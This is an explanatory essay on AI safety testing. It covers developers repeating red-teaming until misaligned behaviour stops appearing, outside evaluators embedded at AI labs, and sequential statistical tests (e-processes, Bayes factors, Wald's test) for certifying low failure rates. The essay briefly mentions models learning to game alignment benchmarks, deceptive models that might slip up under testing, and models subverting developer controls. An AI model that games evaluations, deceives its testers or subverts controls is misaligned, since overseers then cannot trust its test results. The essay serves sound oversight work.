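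Two of the assessment's co-authors replied. The first said that the description was accurate only for fairly mundane behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests. For more serious problems, Anthropic had not trained the model on data resembling a fixed set of tests, and it had not repeated the cycle very intensively for this release. But this co-author conceded that the same problem can arise when the testing methods change, because a developer could still repeat the cycle until its best red-teaming techniques stopped finding misaligned behaviour.

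The second co-author said the actual rule was to continue until the team was "reasonably confident" that no remaining issue was severe enough to delay the launch. If the team had relied heavily on one evaluation during training, it gave more weight to others in its decision. It had not held any evaluations back until the end, but the co-author thought the separation between those used in training and those used for the decision was good enough. The co-author also argued that the earlier snapshots were evidence too, because a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some stage.

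Both co-authors said the assessment was not meant to prove safety. The first said Anthropic considered Claude Opus 4 safe to release because the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even if it tried.

These answers weaken the charge but don't refute it. The argument about earlier snapshots is good because it uses the whole record instead of only the last test. But the rule the second co-author describes still means stopping when the results look acceptable, and it depends on judgement instead of a fixed standard. Readers would need to know how many rounds there were, what changed in each, and which tests influenced the training. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the same complaint about the industry in general: companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

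### Who could check a full log?

A complete log would list every run, with the model version, the source of the prompts, the result, and the reason for any stop or change. Much of this material is confidential. The second co-author suggested that neutral experts might one day read the tens of thousands of pages of examples and small tests in Anthropic's internal documents. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have each arranged for outside evaluators to work inside the company.

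These evaluators can see things that earlier ones could not. Until recently, external evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). An evaluator who sees only that checkpoint can't know how many earlier versions failed.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it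 thinks a redaction was justified. For an earlier project, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

OpenAI signed up four organizations in November 2026: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the project closest to a check of run logs. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can review selected alignment evaluations and a large number of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't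 publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

The other projects cover different parts of the record. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that give Apollo selected checkpoints, evaluation results, and records of changes made during training. Apollo can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR can sample checkpoints and test transcripts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

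NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the projects are too narrow and fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Conversations can reveal a discarded run that is missing from official records. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

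Selected access makes it especially hard to tell whether a developer has left out unfavourable runs. If OpenAI chooses which evaluations Transluce sees, Transluce can check those carefully and still not know how many others there were. To find out, an evaluator would need an automatic record of every run, including abandoned ones, or the right to search the developer's systems for unreported runs. The developer could then publish the number of runs, versions and failures without revealing the prompts, and the evaluator could confirm that those numbers were complete.

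## Which tests keep their guarantee whenever testing stops?

In the test that a developer could pass with 11 clean prompts, the null hypothesis was "no regression". Ville's inequality limits how often a test wrongly rejects its null, so it would have limited false reports of a regression but not false claims of safety. Swapping the hypotheses fixes this. If the null is that the model is unsafe, the developer can claim safety only by rejecting it, so the inequality limits how often the developer falsely claims safety.

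### Betting against "unsafe"

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model fails on fewer than 1% of prompts. The null hypothesis then covers every failure rate of 1% or more. The developer starts with a score of 1 and chooses a lower rate to bet on, say 0.2%. After each prompt, the developer multiplies the score by the probability of the result at 0.2%, divided by its probability at 1%:

clean prompt: 0.998 / 0.99 ≈ 1.008

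failure: 0.002 / 0.01 = 0.2

If the true failure rate is θ, the average multiplier is

(1 − θ) × 0.998/0.99 + θ × 0.2 ≈ 1 − 0.808 × (θ − 0.01).

This equals 1 when θ is 1% and is smaller at every higher rate, so the expected score of an unsafe model never rises above 1. A running score whose expected value is at most 1 whenever testing stops is called an e-process. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A developer who claims safety only when the score reaches 20 therefore falsely claims it at most 5% of the time, at every unsafe failure rate and under every stopping rule. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

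The score reaches 20 after 373 prompts with no failures, and each failure adds about 200 to the number of prompts needed. The table shows the chance that a model has passed by each of the first four points where it can pass.

| Prompts so far | Failures allowed | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.2% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 373 | 0 | 68.9% | 47.4% | 15.4% | 2.4% | 0.05% |
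| 574 | 1 | 89.9% | 71.1% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 0.06% |
| 775 | 2 | 96.5% | 83.4% | 33.5% | 4.1% | 0.06% |
| 976 | 3 | 98.8% | 90.1% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 0.06% |

The 1% column keeps rising if testing continues, but it never exceeds 5%. A model that fails on 2% of prompts passes less than once in a thousand tests, compared with 80% of the time on the 11-prompt test.

*Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) sets out the general theory. It defines an e-variable as a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution the null hypothesis allows. The e-value is the value the e-variable takes on a particular dataset. The paper compares an e-variable to a ticket that costs one dollar and pays out the e-value in dollars. If the null is true, nobody can expect to make money from such tickets, so turning one dollar into 20 is a reason to doubt the null.

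E-values from successive tests can be multiplied, just as the gambler can put the winnings from one ticket into the next. Suppose the developer stops after 200 clean prompts with a score of 5, and an outside evaluator finds this promising enough to continue. The evaluator needs a further factor of 4 to reach 20, which takes 173 clean prompts. The evaluator may bet on a different rate, as long as they choose it before seeing their own results. With p-values, the decision to continue would require a correction. But both testers have to count every prompt. If the developer abandons a low score and starts again at 1, the 5% limit no longer holds.

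The choice of bet affects how quickly a safe model passes but not the error limit. A developer who bets on a failure rate of zero needs only 299 clean prompts, the same number as in an ordinary test with a single look. However, the first failure multiplies the score by zero, and it stays at zero whatever the later results. Grünwald and colleagues call a similar all-or-nothing bet an "irresponsible gamble". Betting on 0.2% takes 74 more clean prompts, but the score can recover from a failure.

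Other researchers have begun to use e-processes with language models. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) also takes "unsafe" as its null. It tests thresholds that govern when a model may act, and limits the chance of certifying a threshold before it is safe. For evaluators who want an estimate instead of a pass or fail, *CELEUS* (2026) builds intervals from e-processes. An evaluator can stop once the interval is narrow enough and still rely on its stated error rate, which optstop's precision rule doesn't guarantee.

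### A Bayes factor with the same guarantee

The score in this example is a Bayes factor for 0.2% against 1%. A developer who doesn't want to bet on one rate can spread the bet over all the safe ones. With the null at exactly 1% and a uniform prior from 0 to 1% for "safe", the Bayes factor after n clean prompts is

100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ⁺¹) / ((n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ).

The Bayes factor reaches 20 after 449 clean prompts, or after about 680 with one failure. It is the average of the scores for bets on every rate between 0 and 1%. Each of those scores has an expected value of at most 1 at every unsafe rate, so their average does too, and the false-claim rate is again at most 5%.

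The uniform prior needs more clean prompts than the bet on 0.2%, but it works better for models closer to the 1% limit. A score that bets on 0.2% tends to shrink if the true rate is between about 0.5% and 1%, even though such a model is safe. The Bayes factor with a uniform prior shifts its weight towards the rates that fit the data, so it eventually passes any model whose true rate is below 1%.

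The guarantee depends on how the prior is spread under the null hypothesis that the model is unsafe. Suppose the developer keeps the uniform prior on the safe side but also spreads the unsafe side uniformly from 1% to 100%. Then 18 passes in a row are enough for a Bayes factor of 20 in favor of safety, and a model that fails on exactly 1% of prompts will pass 18 in a row 83% of the time. Grünwald and colleagues point out that most Bayes factors are no longer e-variables when the null hypothesis includes more than one possibility.

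Grünwald and colleagues also prove that a suitable match nearly always exists. For any prior on the alternative, the analyst looks for the prior on the null that makes the two hypotheses' predictions as similar as possible. If such a prior exists, the resulting Bayes factor is an e-variable. In the threshold test, the matching prior puts all its weight on 1%, the unsafe rate that is hardest to tell from a safe one. They admit that using one prior to determine the other may feel "un-Bayesian", but consider this a minor drawback when it gives a Bayes factor that frequentists can accept.

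### Comparing two models

A comparison of two models is harder because neither rate is known. Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2021), in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, constructed an e-variable for this case. In its simplest form, the evaluator collects results in pairs, one from each model, and bets on a rate a for the old model and b for the new one. The evaluator multiplies the score after each pair by

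(P(old result at a) / P(old result at m)) × (P(new result at b) / P(new result at m)),

where m is the average of a and b. If both models have the same failure rate, the average multiplier is at most 1, whatever that rate is. The evaluator can update a and b from earlier pairs and can stop after any complete pair. Turner and colleagues also checked the Gunel and Dickey Bayes factors, the usual defaults for two-by-two tables, and found that none of the versions that fit this setting is a valid e-variable.

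In simulations, the new test needed about as many observations on average as Fisher's exact test, a standard method that requires a sample size fixed in advance. It needed considerably fewer when the alternative hypothesis was correctly restricted to differences of a certain size.

They also applied it to a Swedish trial that compared inducing labour at 41 and 42 weeks of pregnancy. The researchers stopped the trial early after six stillbirths among 1,379 women in the 42-week group and none among 1,381 in the 41-week group. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.015, but it wrongly assumes that the researchers had fixed those group sizes in advance. Turner and colleagues didn't know the order of the births, so they tried 1,000 random orders. When they used prior information about the stillbirth rate and the likely difference between the groups, the e-value reached 20 before the sixth death in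 every order. An earlier analysis of the same trial had produced Bayes factors of only 1 to 5.4, depending on the prior.

For measurements, the default t-test keeps its guarantee whenever testing stops, because its 1/σ prior makes the Bayes factor an e-variable. Grünwald and colleagues prove that this Bayes factor also grows as fast as possible for most priors on the effect size, though their proof doesn't cover the Cauchy prior. No prior like 1/σ is known for failure rates, and in *Safe Testing*, Grünwald and colleagues saw no easy way to allow full optional stopping for two-by-two tables. Turner and colleagues solved that problem by analysing the data in small blocks.

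However, its null hypothesis is that the two rates are equal. Rejecting it shows that the models differ, and the error it limits is a false alarm. A no-regression claim needs the opposite null, that the new model is worse by at least some tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is one percentage point and the developer sends every prompt to both models. Let D be 1 if only the new model fails, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The developer can multiply the score by

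1 + 0.4 × (0.01 − D).

Each prompt multiplies the score by 1.004 if both models pass or both fail, by 0.604 if only the new model fails, and by 1.404 if only the old model fails. If the new model is worse by at least one percentage point, D averages at least 0.01, so the average multiplier is at most 1. If the models never disagree, the score reaches 20 after 751 prompts. If each model fails on 1% of prompts, independently of the other, it takes roughly 1,300 prompts on average. Unlike the 11-prompt test, this test doesn't require the developer to know the old model's failure rate.

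*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses scores of this kind to decide whether an update improved a model's accuracy, worsened it or left it within a tolerance. It runs four one-sided tests on the same data. A wrong decision requires falsely rejecting one of at most two true null hypotheses, so each score has to reach 40 instead of 20 to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

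Their method also reduces the amount of human grading needed. A language model judges every prompt, and people label a random selection to correct for the judge's mistakes. Zhou, Xie and Liu make the chance of labeling each prompt at least proportional to how far the true result could fall below the judge's prediction. In simulations, the standard way of concentrating labels where the judge is unsure needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. This happened because the correction gives extra weight to prompts that people rarely label. If the judge were wrong about one of those, the score would drop sharply, so the bets have to stay small.

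### Planned designs

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, uses the same running score but adds a lower boundary at which the model fails. Suppose the developer accepts a 5% chance of passing a model with a 1% failure rate and a 10% chance of failing one with a 0.2% rate. Wald's approximate boundaries are then

pass: (1 − 0.10) / 0.05 = 18

fail: 0.10 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.105.

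A model passes after 360 prompts without a failure, and two early failures end the test. For a model with a 0.2% failure rate, the test takes about 500 prompts on average, about a third fewer than the 773 needed by a test with a fixed number of prompts and the same error limits.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026, at the machine-learning conference ICML), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found a similar reduction in trials. Their null hypothesis is that the capability rate is at or above the limit, and they found that Wald's test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. They also applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several well-known negative results came from tests too small to support the policy claims attached to them.

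Wald's test requires the developer to stop if the score reaches the lower boundary. If the developer continues after a failing result, the guaranteed limit on the chance of a false pass is 1/18, or 5.6%, for a passing score of 18. The e-process with a threshold of 20 has no lower boundary. It needs about 620 prompts on average for the same model, which is still fewer than the fixed test.

Planned interim looks, the usual method in clinical trials, also give up some of that freedom. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of efficient language model evaluation, distinguishes staged methods like these from anytime-valid ones, which allow a check after every result. The two can need similar numbers of prompts. A developer who commits to exactly four looks can pass a model at 360 prompts with no failures, 561 with one, 762 with two or 963 with three. The chance of passing a model with a 1%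 failure rate is then just under 5%. This plan needs 13 fewer prompts than the e-process at each look, but the developer must stop after prompt 963 even if the model hasn't passed.

A developer using a Bayesian design can get a similar result by calculating the design's error rates before the test. Suppose the developer starts with a uniform prior from 0 to 100% and stops once the posterior probability that the failure rate is below 1% reaches 95%. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 1% then has a 10.8% chance of passing before its fourth failure. Requiring 97.9% instead lowers that chance to just under 5%, but a model with no failures then needs 384 prompts to pass rather than 298. The calculation can be exact for pass/fail data, while more complicated designs need simulation.

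The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends this kind of preparation. In *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of its draft guidance, the FDA asks companies to specify and justify the prior in the trial protocol, define success carefully, and show how the design is likely to perform, generally by simulation. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, interprets this to mean that companies may use Bayesian methods but have to justify the whole design in advance. An AI developer could publish the same details before a safety test. But the calculated error rate applies only to the planned stopping rule, so adding a fifth look would require a new calculation.

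### What the guarantee costs

Models close to the limit need far more prompts. *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable* (2026) gives the fastest possible growth of the score. For a true rate θ and a limit of 1%, the logarithm of the score can grow per prompt by at most

θ × log(θ/0.01) + (1 − θ) × log((1 − θ)/0.99)

on average. Dividing log 20 by this number gives the fewest prompts, on average, for any test with a 5% error limit that is certain to pass the model eventually.

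| True failure rate | Fewest prompts on average, for a 1% limit |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 440 |
| 0.2% | 620 |
| 0.5% | 1,940 |
| 0.7% | 5,900 |
| 0.9% | 57,000 |

No choice of bet avoids this slowdown, because a rate of 0.9% produces almost the same data as a rate of 1%. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) finds the same slowdown in comparisons of two versions when the true difference approaches the tolerance. A developer who needs an answer within a few hundred prompts has to build a model whose rate is well below the limit or accept a looser limit.

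Testing for several harms at once also increases the number of prompts needed for each one. A developer who makes separate claims about 16 policy areas, each with at most a 5% chance of error, could make at least one false claim 56% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi recommend standard corrections, the simplest of which divides the 5% by the number of claims. The score in each area would then have to reach 320, which takes 717 clean prompts instead of 373. A developer who makes only the single claim that every area is below the limit needs no correction, because that claim can be false only if an unsafe area passes its own test.

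Anytime-valid tests don't correct for grading errors, so the 5% limit on false passes applies to the failure rate the grader would report. FAR.AI's grader missed 23.6% of successful attacks. With that grader, a model that fails on 1.3% of prompts appears to fail on just under 1%, and it will eventually pass the test with the uniform prior. A developer who knows the miss rate can lower the failure-rate threshold to 0.76% and reduce the bet in proportion, and then needs 488 prompts with no reported failures to pass.

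Dependence between prompts can weaken the guarantee more. Suppose the prompts come in batches of ten near-copies that all pass or all fail. A run of 373 clean prompts then contains only 38 independent results, and a model that fails on 1% of batches has a 68% chance of passing them all. The developer could score each batch as one result, but would then need 373 clean batches. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in model evaluation generally, where sequential methods that relax the assumption of independence need more samples.

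The guarantee also covers only prompts from the source used in testing. A model can pass on a list of easy requests and fail on the ones that real users send. Zhou, Xie and Liu define their target as the average over a fixed pool of prompts, so even a correct decision about the pool may not hold for the prompts the model receives in use.

### The Bayesian objection

Many Bayesians think that error rates are the wrong target. A regulator wants to know how probable it is that a model that has passed is unsafe. The 5% limit applies to how often an unsafe model would pass, and the two numbers can differ widely if most models submitted for testing are unsafe. The FDA's draft listed calibration to the false positive rate as its first approach to design. In response, *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, said that this "does not sound encouraging" and warned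 that mixing Bayesian and frequentist reasoning can end in a mess.

Part of the objection is that a verdict shouldn't depend on how many looks at the data a developer had planned. This applies to tests with planned looks and to Bayesian designs with calculated error rates, but not to e-processes. An e-process's score depends only on the results and the bets, so it satisfies both the stopping rule principle and the error limit.

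Whether the regulator should care about error rates depends on whose prior is available. A posterior probability is only as reliable as its prior, and a developer has an interest in choosing a favourable one. The limit on the error rate holds even if the developer's prior is badly wrong, because a poor prior only makes a safe model take longer to pass.

A Bayesian regulator can still use the score. When a model passes, its observed failure rate is below 1%, so 1% fits the data better than any other unsafe rate. Any other prior on the unsafe rates would therefore make the Bayes factor larger, so it is at least 20 for a regulator who accepts the developer's prior on the safe rates. If that regulator started with odds of 9 to 1 that the model was unsafe, the odds are now at least 20 to 9 that it is safe, a probability of at least 69%. To reach 95% from the same starting odds, the regulator would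 have to require a score of 171, which takes 639 prompts without a failure when the bet is on 0.2%.
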